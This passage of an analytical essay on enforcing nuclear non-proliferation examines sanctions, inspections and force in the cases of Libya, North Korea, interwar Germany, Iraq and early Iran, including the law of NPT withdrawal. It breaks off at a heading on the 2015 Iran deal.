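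Petrovics did find that the odds of a country cutting back were about 80 percent higher after it signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Foreign aid had no clear effect. Petrovics's explanation is that lasting cooperation reassures a government about its security in a way that a single payment does not. Another possibility is that suppliers sign such agreements with governments that are already losing interest in the bomb.

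Bekaj (2025), in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, estimates that sanctions on their own succeed 20 to 30 percent of the time and recommends combining them with inducements such as trade, aid and security guarantees. In Bekaj's count, only Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes voluntarily after major nuclear sanctions. But Fuhrmann lists the sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 as a failure, because the country went on to build six bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, after its troops had left the war in Angola and as the white minority government was preparing to give up power. There are so few cases that reclassifying one noticeably changes the success rate.

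Miller argues that inducements work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, whose model of inspections with Jane Vaynman appeared earlier, replied in the roundtable that the two work the same way, since a reward, like a penalty, has to be large enough and depend on what the government does. Coe thinks American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. That seems right, and it means that general success rates for sanctions or inducements are of limited use without knowing what each government believed would happen if it complied.

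### Libya

Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 under Muammar Qaddafi, who nevertheless spent decades trying to obtain a bomb. From 1997 Libya bought equipment from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. It received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, ordered 10,000 of a better design, and acquired drawings of a warhead. Libyan engineers made slow progress, and much of the equipment was still in crates when inspectors arrived.

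Libya was under sanctions for most of this time, though mainly for terrorism. The United States cut off almost all trade in 1986. The Security Council banned flights and arms sales in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 and the Council suspended its sanctions, but the American sanctions remained.

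In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan intelligence officials offered to discuss weapons of mass destruction with Britain. The talks went slowly. In October, American and British officials had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board, bound for Libya. Qaddafi's government then let American and British experts visit its sites, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Aircraft took the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee in January 2004, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions that year.

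American officials who credited the invasion of Iraq could point out that Libya made its approach just before the war began and its announcement six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Those who credited sanctions and diplomacy could point out that Libya had begun secret talks with the United States in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade, and had offered to give up chemical weapons. Its oil industry badly needed American equipment and investment, and Washington had made clear that the remaining sanctions would stay until it was satisfied about Libya's weapons.

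Neither sanctions nor fear of invasion fully explains Libya's decision to disarm. Libya placed its largest centrifuge orders after the UN sanctions had eased and while it was seeking better relations with Washington, so economic pressure had not persuaded Qaddafi to stop by then. Fear of invasion does not explain why he expected disarmament to bring safety. He expected this because British and American negotiators convinced Libya that they wanted a change of policy, not a change of regime. The seizure of the ship also mattered, because it showed that Western intelligence had penetrated the network and that Libya could no longer hope to finish the work in secret. The programme was also going badly, so Libya had less to lose by giving it up. The case is good evidence that sanctions can contribute to a settlement when relief is available, but it provides little evidence of how much they can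 do alone.

In 2011 an uprising began in Libya, and NATO aircraft, acting under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians, helped the rebels win. The rebels killed Qaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that Libya's disarmament deal was a trick to make the country defenceless before an invasion. Soltanieh, a former Iranian ambassador to the IAEA, cites Libya and Iraq as examples of what a state can expect if it gives up its weapons. Soltanieh is wrong that Libya's past enrichment work served as a pretext for the attack, but the broader complaint that disarming leaves a state open to attack is harder to dismiss. Miller, who thinks sanctions work, lists the Libyan intervention, the invasion of Iraq and the American exit from the nuclear deal with Iran among the decisions that have made American promises less credible.

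In terms of the inequality above, Libya raised r, because other leaders saw a government disarm, receive the promised relief and then lose a war to some of the countries that had made the promises. However, governments that want a bomb have a motive to cite this lesson, and it did not create North Korea's programme, since North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011. It is also unclear whether Qaddafi's struggling engineers would have produced a weapon in time to deter NATO from intervening.

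### North Korea's first crisis and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it nuclear power plants. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

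IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, and analysed samples of its waste. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had purified plutonium several times over about three years. The waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea had presented. The agency concluded that North Korea had more plutonium than it had presented, but could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

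American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold more waste. The agency demanded a special inspection of both in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, in return for talks with Washington. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier.

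The United States began to seek UN sanctions and drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and returned with an offer to freeze the programme, which became the Agreed Framework of October 1994. Roberts records that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, considered sanctions instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders. The Security Council had only threatened sanctions at that point, so Gallucci's judgement supports the view that threatening sanctions achieves more than imposing them, though North Korea also faced a possible war and had been offered generous terms.

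Under the agreement, North Korea would freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors, and later dismantle them. The United States would arrange for two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The two governments would also reduce barriers to trade and move towards normal relations. Inspectors would monitor the freeze but would have to wait years for answers about 1992, because North Korea did not have to account for its past nuclear work until the new reactors were well advanced.

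The freeze held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the fuel oil often arrived late, Washington eased its sanctions slowly, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the replacement reactors until August 2002. North Korea, for its part, had been buying enrichment technology from Khan's network since the late 1990s. After American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor and expelled the inspectors. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003.

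NIPP sees the case as a failure of resolve, because North Korea compromised only under military threat and Washington switched from threats to inducements once it had a signature. Miller places more blame on the United States, arguing in the CNAS article that North Korea violated only the spirit of the deal, and did so after Washington had repeatedly delayed the benefits. This understates the violation, because the Agreed Framework committed North Korea to implementing an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. Still, the American response made matters worse. Enrichment was years from producing a bomb, and ending the deal over it removed the limits on North Korea's plutonium, which it could use much sooner.

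### The tests and the UN sanctions

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. In February the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which discussed the matter but did not agree even on a statement. China began hosting six-country talks in August. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty, but a dispute began almost at once over American action against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006.

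The Council answered every test with a new resolution.

| Nuclear test | Resolution | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods and luxuries; asset freezes |
| May 2009 | 1874 | Ban on all arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| February 2013 | 2094 | Restrictions on banking and transfers of cash |
| January 2016 | 2270 | Inspection of all cargo; restrictions on exports of coal and iron |
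| September 2016 | 2321 | A ceiling on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | Ban on textile exports; a ceiling on imports of refined fuel |

For ten years these sanctions targeted weapons, technology and luxury goods for the leadership. China, which accounted for most of North Korea's trade, feared the country's collapse more than its nuclear weapons and kept the sanctions narrow. The Security Council did not target the whole economy until 2016 and 2017. Two further resolutions in 2017, passed after missile tests, banned all coal exports and ordered countries to send North Korean workers home. North Korea's official exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, according to South Korean estimates.

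By then North Korea had tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb and missiles that could reach the United States. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019 and offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Council lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more, and the meeting failed. Kim's request suggests that the later sanctions hurt. But they came a decade after the first test. Davenport reports research showing that sanctions are most likely to change a government's behaviour in their first two and a half years.

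North Korea also found other sources of money. Ships transferred oil and coal at sea to hide the cargo's origin, and UN experts were investigating cyberattacks carried out between 2017 and 2023 that they suspected had brought in about $3 billion. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have tightened the sanctions after new missile tests. Russia then began buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and in late 2024 North Korea also sent soldiers.

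On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed at the end of April. Every sanction stayed in place, but the body that reported violations, including Russia's, was gone. Eleven countries led by the United States, South Korea and Japan set up their own monitoring team that October, but it represents only governments that already support the sanctions. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy grew by 3.7 percent in 2024, the fastest rate in eight years.

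The sanctions resolutions have no expiry date, so they bind every UN member until the Council votes to end them, but North Korea's arsenal has kept growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2026 that the country had about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more (DW), up from 50 warheads a year earlier (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). Other figures vary widely. In August Trump spoke of 57 weapons and announced that he would meet Kim later in the year, while South Korea's defence minister told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The minister later said that this range came from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). North Korea has also written its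 nuclear status into its constitution (Han, *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, 2026).

North Korea is the clearest case of sanctions failing to reverse a nuclear programme, and Miller's theory predicts this kind of failure. The country had little trade with the United States to lose, and its leaders thought the bomb essential to their survival. The case is much weaker evidence about whether sanctions would deter a government with more to lose. The sanctions may have slowed the programme, but nobody knows how many warheads North Korea would have built without them.

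### Leaving the NPT

Article X of the NPT gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The party must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are.

The withdrawal clause was a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Nielsen and Simpson (2004) explain. It begins with an unconditional sovereign right to withdraw and then attaches conditions to it. The drafters also had to satisfy countries such as Italy and West Germany, which worried about what would happen to them if NATO dissolved. Without a right to withdraw, some of the most important candidates would not have joined.

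Lawyers disagree about how much the conditions restrict the right to withdraw. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner 2012) starts from a right of unilateral withdrawal, and the clause does leave the decision to the departing state. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the duty to give reasons would have little point if nobody could assess them, so the Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are adequate. Bunn and Rhinelander add that the UN Charter lets the Council act against a withdrawal that could threaten international peace (*The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2005).

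These positions conflict less than they appear to. Even if a government has the right to leave a treaty, the Security Council can still order it to accept inspectors or face sanctions, because the Council's powers do not depend on treaty membership. In 2006 the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and also ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons. The order to abandon the weapons binds North Korea whether or not it is still a party to the treaty.

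When North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it argued that 89 days of its notice had already run in 1993, so it needed to wait only one more. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that this left the Council a single day to respond. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice and reviving it a decade later, and many governments considered the withdrawal invalid. But a new notice would have taken effect that April anyway. The parties have never formally decided whether North Korea is still a member, and the chairs of their meetings have avoided the question.

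A more important question is whether a state may withdraw while it is in breach. Article X does not rule this out. But under a general principle of law, nobody should profit from their own wrong, and it is odd to call an event "extraordinary" if the departing state caused it. In 1993, one of North Korea's reasons for withdrawing was the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, which North Korea had provoked by making a false declaration. The objection is persuasive, but a ruling that North Korea was still bound by the treaty would not have put inspectors back into Yongbyon.

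For this reason, most proposals accept that a violator can leave and try to reduce what it gains by leaving. The simplest is to hold it liable for what it did as a member. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but not its responsibility for past ones. A statement on withdrawal published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, applies this rule to the NPT, saying that a state that leaves before correcting its violations is still accountable for them. The Security Council affirmed the same principle in resolution 1887 in 2009.

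A second proposal is to make countries return imported nuclear material and equipment if they leave the NPT or violate their safeguards agreements. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country belongs to the NPT, so a country that leaves can lawfully send the inspectors home and keep the reactors it imported. Resolution 1887 encouraged exporters to require such returns, and some suppliers already write this into their contracts. But the requirement is hard to enforce, because a radioactive reactor is hard to remove from a country that refuses to give it up.

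Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, has argued for safeguards that would continue after withdrawal, and for a standing Security Council resolution that would treat withdrawal by a violator as a threat to peace. In the January 2020 proposals that Ford describes, Goldschmidt accepts that nobody can deny states the right to withdraw and looks for ways to discourage them from using it. Ford observes that the failure to act has not come from a lack of ideas. A standing resolution would need the consent of all five permanent members, each of which might one day want to protect a government that withdraws.

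These measures would work best against a country that built its nuclear industry with foreign help. They would have recovered little from North Korea, which built the Yongbyon plutonium reactor itself from a published British design and bought its centrifuge technology from smugglers.

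## Disarmament imposed by force: Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991

North Korea could expel its inspectors because they had no military force to back them. Germany after the First World War and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 were less able to resist because both had just lost a war. The victors made disarmament a condition of peace, gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and could threaten to use force again. If outsiders can ever make an unwilling government disarm, they should have been able to do it in these two countries.

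### The limits on Germany

The Allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 without German negotiators and accepted only minor changes after Germany saw the text. The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000, and it banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. Germany also had to end conscription, abolish its General Staff (the officers who planned its wars), close most of its arms factories and keep its troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. Allied soldiers occupied much of it.

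Inter-Allied Commissions of Control for the army, navy and air force supervised the disarmament. Their members had the right to visit any place in Germany as often as they liked. But the Allies told Germany to set up a liaison committee to coordinate the work, and its first head was a general who strongly opposed the treaty. According to NIPP, liaison officers often blocked or delayed visits, citing safety, and sites nearly always knew when a surprise inspection was coming.

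Germany destroyed almost all its tanks and heavy guns, but much of its evasion involved people and knowledge, which inspectors could not scrap. The army kept its General Staff under the name "Troops Office". The Allies had required officers to serve for 25 years and other soldiers for 12, to stop Germany from building up a reserve by passing large numbers of young men through the army. The army used these long terms to train a highly skilled core that a later government could expand. It also kept close ties with paramilitary groups full of former soldiers.

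Other work moved abroad. Krupp, a leading German arms maker, developed artillery and tanks at plants it owned in Sweden and the Netherlands, and shipyards in several countries built submarines to German designs. Much of this was legal, because the treaty banned Germany from importing and exporting arms but did not prohibit German firms from making them abroad. At home, Krupp's designers called their tanks "tractors", and Germany trained military pilots under the cover of its state airline, Lufthansa, founded in 1926.

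After Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922, their armies began to cooperate in secret. Germany tested tanks at Kazan and aircraft at Lipetsk, where almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained. The control commissions had no right to inspect Soviet territory. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the cooperation in a speech to parliament, and the Allies did nothing about it.

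### Why Britain and France stopped enforcing

Threats of occupation worked in the early years. In 1920 the Allies threatened to occupy German territory unless Germany reduced its army, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A similar ultimatum in 1921, which threatened occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, also succeeded. France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, but they did so because Germany had fallen behind on reparations, its payments for war damage. Germany responded by refusing to admit French and Belgian inspectors for most of the year, which set back disarmament. Afterwards France felt unable to act without Britain.

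France had suffered enormous damage in the war and saw strict enforcement as essential to its security. Britain wanted a stable Germany, worried more about communism and French dominance than about German rearmament, and increasingly thought the treaty too harsh. The two governments had hinted that they would withdraw from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if Germany had disarmed. In December 1924 the control commission reported that Germany had not. Among other things, Germany had rebuilt its General Staff, kept too much equipment and failed to reorganise its police.

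Germany then proposed a security treaty, which the governments signed at Locarno in October 1925. Under the treaty, Germany voluntarily accepted the demilitarisation of the Rhineland for the first time, which seemed to give France some of the security it had sought through disarmament. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, and the control commissions closed a year later with most of the disputes unresolved. The League of Nations became responsible for investigating violations, but it had no inspectors or troops in Germany and never carried out an investigation.

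NIPP blames the decision on fatigue and wishful thinking, but it was easier to defend at the time, because none of the violations had yet given Germany an army that could defeat France. Coe and Vaynman also found that the British and the French both believed the intrusive supervision had worked. The Allies mostly missed how useful the violations would be to a government that wanted to rearm quickly.

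Hitler became chancellor in 1933. He expanded the secret programmes for two years, and in March 1935 he announced conscription, an air force and an army of 36 divisions. The British, French and Italian leaders protested in April. In June, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 percent the size of the British navy. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France would act only with Britain, and Britain suggested leaving the matter to the League. NIPP reports that historians agree the French could quickly have driven the Germans out. Both governments had greatly overestimated German strength, partly because Hitler exaggerated it.

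Inspectors and occupying troops had therefore kept Germany weak while they stayed. It is less clear that staying longer would have solved the problem. NIPP accepts that a long occupation could have destabilised the country and that the threat of occupation may have increased German resentment of the treaty.

### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors gave Iraq good reports while it hid a nuclear weapons programme. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes the programme. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor complex Iraq had bought from France. The Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, responded by spending more on the programme and hiding it better. His scientists avoided foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies and tried several ways of enriching uranium. In 1986 they separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets.

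Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, then began a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb within six months, using research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, before the scientists could finish. Two scholars think that Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. American intelligence was as surprised as the IAEA by how far the programme had got.

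In April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687. Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which went to the IAEA. Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who first led UNSCOM, recalls in *Iraq Disarmed* (2023) that the United States had wanted UNSCOM to do the nuclear work as well, because the IAEA had failed so badly. Under a compromise, the Council gave the task to the IAEA's Director General personally, so that the agency's more cautious governing bodies could not interfere. Ekéus considered the control commission in Germany UNSCOM's only precedent.

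The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association notes, and tied the end of sanctions to disarmament. The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, including the oil exports on which its economy depended. But the coalition left no troops in Iraq to support the inspectors, and Saddam stayed in power, though Council members had privately assumed that his government would soon collapse.

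### What the inspectors found

Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed 53 missiles and some chemical weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June, IAEA inspectors with a tip from American intelligence found trucks loaded with calutrons, machines Iraq used to enrich uranium. Guards fired into the air while the team took photographs. Later that year, inspectors found documents on the design of the nuclear programme. Armed Iraqis held the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers.

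Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, had advised Saddam to declare only what outsiders already knew about. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the rest in 1991, which broke the resolution because it required Iraq to hand the weapons over. Inspectors had not seen the destruction, and Iraq had also destroyed many of the records.

Iraq also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, attributed the refusal to Iraq's belief that sanctions would continue as long as inspectors were there. In August 1995, Kamel fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq admitted to the crash nuclear programme and to having made biological weapons, and blamed Kamel for the earlier lies. The admissions were a large step towards honesty, but they also proved that Iraq had deceived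 the inspectors for four years, so UNSCOM searched harder.

The table compares what the UN inspectors reported early in 1999 with what the Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004, as NIPP summarises both.

| Programme | Destroyed or accounted for by 1999 | Unresolved in 1999 | Conclusion in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | More than 38,000 munitions and almost 700 tonnes of agent | Production of the nerve agent VX; weapons Iraq said it had destroyed alone | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 |
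| Biological | The main production plant and 22 tonnes of growth medium | How many weapons Iraq had made and whether any were left | Iraq had apparently destroyed its weapons but kept some seed stocks |
| Missiles | All but 2 of 819 Scud missiles | Warheads, propellant and missiles made in Iraq | Iraq had apparently kept no Scuds after 1991 |
| Nuclear | All weapons-usable material removed | Whether any hidden equipment remained | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 |

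### The 1998 bombing and the 2003 invasion

Iraq risked little by blocking an inspection. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes a favourite tactic of delaying inspectors for an hour or two while Iraqis cleared a site. Saddam knew that the worst likely response was more of the same sanctions or a very limited military strike.

The Security Council was also divided. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament before the Council lifted any sanctions. France and Russia, which both hoped to do business with Iraq, wanted to reward partial progress. Iraq encouraged the split with commercial offers and bribes. Its imports had fallen from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year under full sanctions. They rose to $13.7 billion by 2000, after the Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other supplies. Much of the increase was trade that the Council had approved,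 though there was also plenty of corruption, and NIPP treats the recovery as a sign of it.

In October 1997 Iraq accused American inspectors of spying and expelled most of them. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated their return in February 1998 by agreeing that diplomats would accompany some inspections, but Iraq stopped cooperating again in October. In November, under threat of attack, it promised full cooperation. On 15 December the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to do its work, while UNSCOM reported new restrictions and no progress. The United States and Britain began bombing the next day and continued for 70 hours. The strikes damaged Iraq's missile programme, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost four years. NIPP calls the operation counterproductive because it made Iraq more convinced that sanctions would never end and less willing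 to cooperate.

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush threatened to invade Iraq. In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply, and the inspectors returned that month. They found some undeclared rockets designed for chemical weapons and two types of missile that had flown farther than allowed in tests. They found no nuclear weapons work, but could not resolve the old questions about VX and anthrax. The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded on 20 March 2003, against the wishes of most UN members.

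The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles, but it concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, so Iraq's disarmament might not have lasted. Scholars still disagree about why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who emphasise weapons and terrorism and those who think the main purpose was to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, the invasion was hardly an act of enforcement, and Iraq could probably not have prevented it by complying.

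### Why Iraq obstructed inspections

The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam while UN inspectors were at work. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on earlier research into captured Iraqi records, argue that this made thorough inspections dangerous for him. The CIA had placed agents in UN teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, where they could learn how Saddam's guards protected him. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam.

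Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government would also be most likely to hide weapons in the palaces and the Special Security Office. Recordings of Saddam's meetings are more convincing, because in them he and his officials discuss whether giving the inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That does not fit the early 1990s, when Iraq lied about programmes it really had. *Sanctions with Inspectors* explains those years better. Iraqi leaders feared that each new admission would bring more punishment and embarrass the governments that defended them at the UN. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a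 piece of bread" in return. By 1998 the American government had made clear that sanctions would remain as long as he was in power, so complying could no longer get them lifted.

NIPP repeats a different, once popular explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records.

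### Why a complying state may fail to prove it

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes the dilemma Iraq had created for itself. If it kept denying everything, sanctions would continue, but if it revealed more, it would show that it had lied before, and sanctions would probably continue anyway. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials, who were afraid of angering him by disclosing too much, even when they had permission. He ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the outline of a talk Braut-Hegghammer gave at the Belfer Center.

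Iraq, for example, had made its own oxidiser for Scud fuel, and to conceal this it hid or destroyed its records of how much propellant it had produced and used. UNSCOM then could not account for the propellant and suspected that Iraq had kept some missiles that used it. Iraq had no such missiles, and the records might have shown this.

A reputation for skilful concealment also makes a clean inspection less persuasive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a country is hiding weapons, and inspectors then find nothing. That chance falls to about 29 percent (0.08/(0.08 + 0.2)) if the inspectors would have found hidden weapons nine times out of ten, but only to about 78 percent (0.72/(0.72 + 0.2)) if they would have found them one time in ten. American intelligence agencies reasoned much like this in 2002. Coe and Vaynman report that their case against Iraq rested almost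 entirely on presumption, and that the lack of direct evidence did not trouble the agencies because they expected Iraq to hide it well.

Saddam may not have realized how much persuading he had to do. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he knew he had no weapons and felt that the United States must know it too.

Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors could have proved Iraq's innocence, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country after its government had fallen. Its success does not show that inspectors could have been as certain while Saddam was in power and officials feared for their lives if they talked.

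### Comparing four cases of enforcement

NIPP's study compared Germany and Iraq with North Korea and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, using the same twelve questions for each case. The first three concern the violator: whether its type of government made cheating more likely, what it hoped to gain, and whether it had accepted the agreement freely. The next three cover whether the agreement had weaknesses, how easily the violator could hide the forbidden items, and how blatant and serious the violation was. Another three cover who responded, what they did, and whether adding inducements to penalties helped. The last three cover the violator's countermeasures, whether one side cared more than the other, and why deterrence failed and compliance did or did not return.

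The study concludes that unequal stakes may matter most. In every case except Krasnoyarsk, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Saddam thought his survival was at risk, while for the American government Iraq was one problem among several. In late 1998 the American government was also dealing with President Clinton's impeachment and with Kosovo, where it needed French and Russian help. The problem is worse when many countries share responsibility for enforcement. Roberts observed in 2001 that multilateral arms control depends heavily on a few especially interested states to get the others to act.

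This explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, since we tend to judge how much a government cared by how long it persisted. France in the early 1920s is a useful check because, by NIPP's own account, it had at least as much at stake as Germany, but it could not enforce the treaty alone. Enforcement required British support as well as a French government that cared enough.

NIPP also says that when a government is authoritarian or has signed under duress, the threat of military action "may be" the most effective inducement. The best evidence is Germany's response to the ultimatums of 1920 and 1921, and Iraq's readmission of inspectors in 2002. The Allies made specific demands of Germany, which could expect to avoid occupation by meeting them. Iraq could readmit the inspectors but had no stockpiles left to surrender, and it was invaded anyway. The 1998 bombing of Iraq failed even to keep the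 inspectors in the country. The one violation in the study that ended peacefully, at Krasnoyarsk, involved no threat of force or any other specific penalty.

As an alternative, NIPP suggests giving inspectors armed escorts authorized to use force. Escorts would make inspectors harder to turn away, but if Coe and Vaynman are right about Saddam's fears, foreign soldiers at his palaces would have given him even more reason to refuse.

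A more serious weakness is how NIPP chose its cases. All four involve a violation, so they cannot show how often threats prevent cheating or how often governments comply without them. NIPP concedes that critics might call the sample skewed, but replies that agreements nobody violated are rare. That does not answer the objection, because a fair test would also include agreements that the parties mostly kept, and periods of compliance such as the destruction of American and Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty.

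The study mentions two successes outside its four cases. West Germany and Japan accepted disarmament after 1945, and NIPP attributes this to their complete defeat, in contrast to Germany in 1918 and Iraq in 1991. Total defeat and occupation probably made a difference, but the victors also became the two countries' allies and protectors, and by the mid-1950s the United States wanted both to rearm.

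## Iran from 2002 to 2026: sanctions, a negotiated deal and air strikes

Iran has belonged to the NPT since the treaty entered into force in 1970. Since 2002 other governments have responded to its nuclear programme with inspections, sanctions, sabotage, a detailed agreement and two bombing campaigns. Inspectors measured Iran's uranium closely until June 2025, so the effects of most of these responses can be compared.

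### From exposure to UN sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium and another at Arak to make heavy water, which is useful in reactors that produce plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent.

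Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation, because the rule Iran then followed did not require a state to describe a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, in 2003. Clear violations emerged when inspectors began asking questions. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

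Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and to apply the Additional Protocol from that December. The Board made no formal finding while the talks continued. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and on 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month.

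The UN Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed its first sanctions, on trade in nuclear and missile technology. It tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for every round, after weakening several of the drafts.

Iran expanded enrichment anyway, from 164 centrifuges running together in April 2006 to about 19,000 installed by 2013, roughly half of which were operating. It also built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders exposed in 2009. A computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

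American and European sanctions on Iran's banks and oil, mostly from 2012, hurt its economy far more than the UN sanctions did, and its oil exports roughly halved. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted, as president, and by November Iran had agreed to freeze most of its nuclear programme. The sanctions helped bring about this agreement, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment. As in Libya, pressure led to a settlement once the government was offered relief on terms it could accept.

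### The 2015 deal and breakout time

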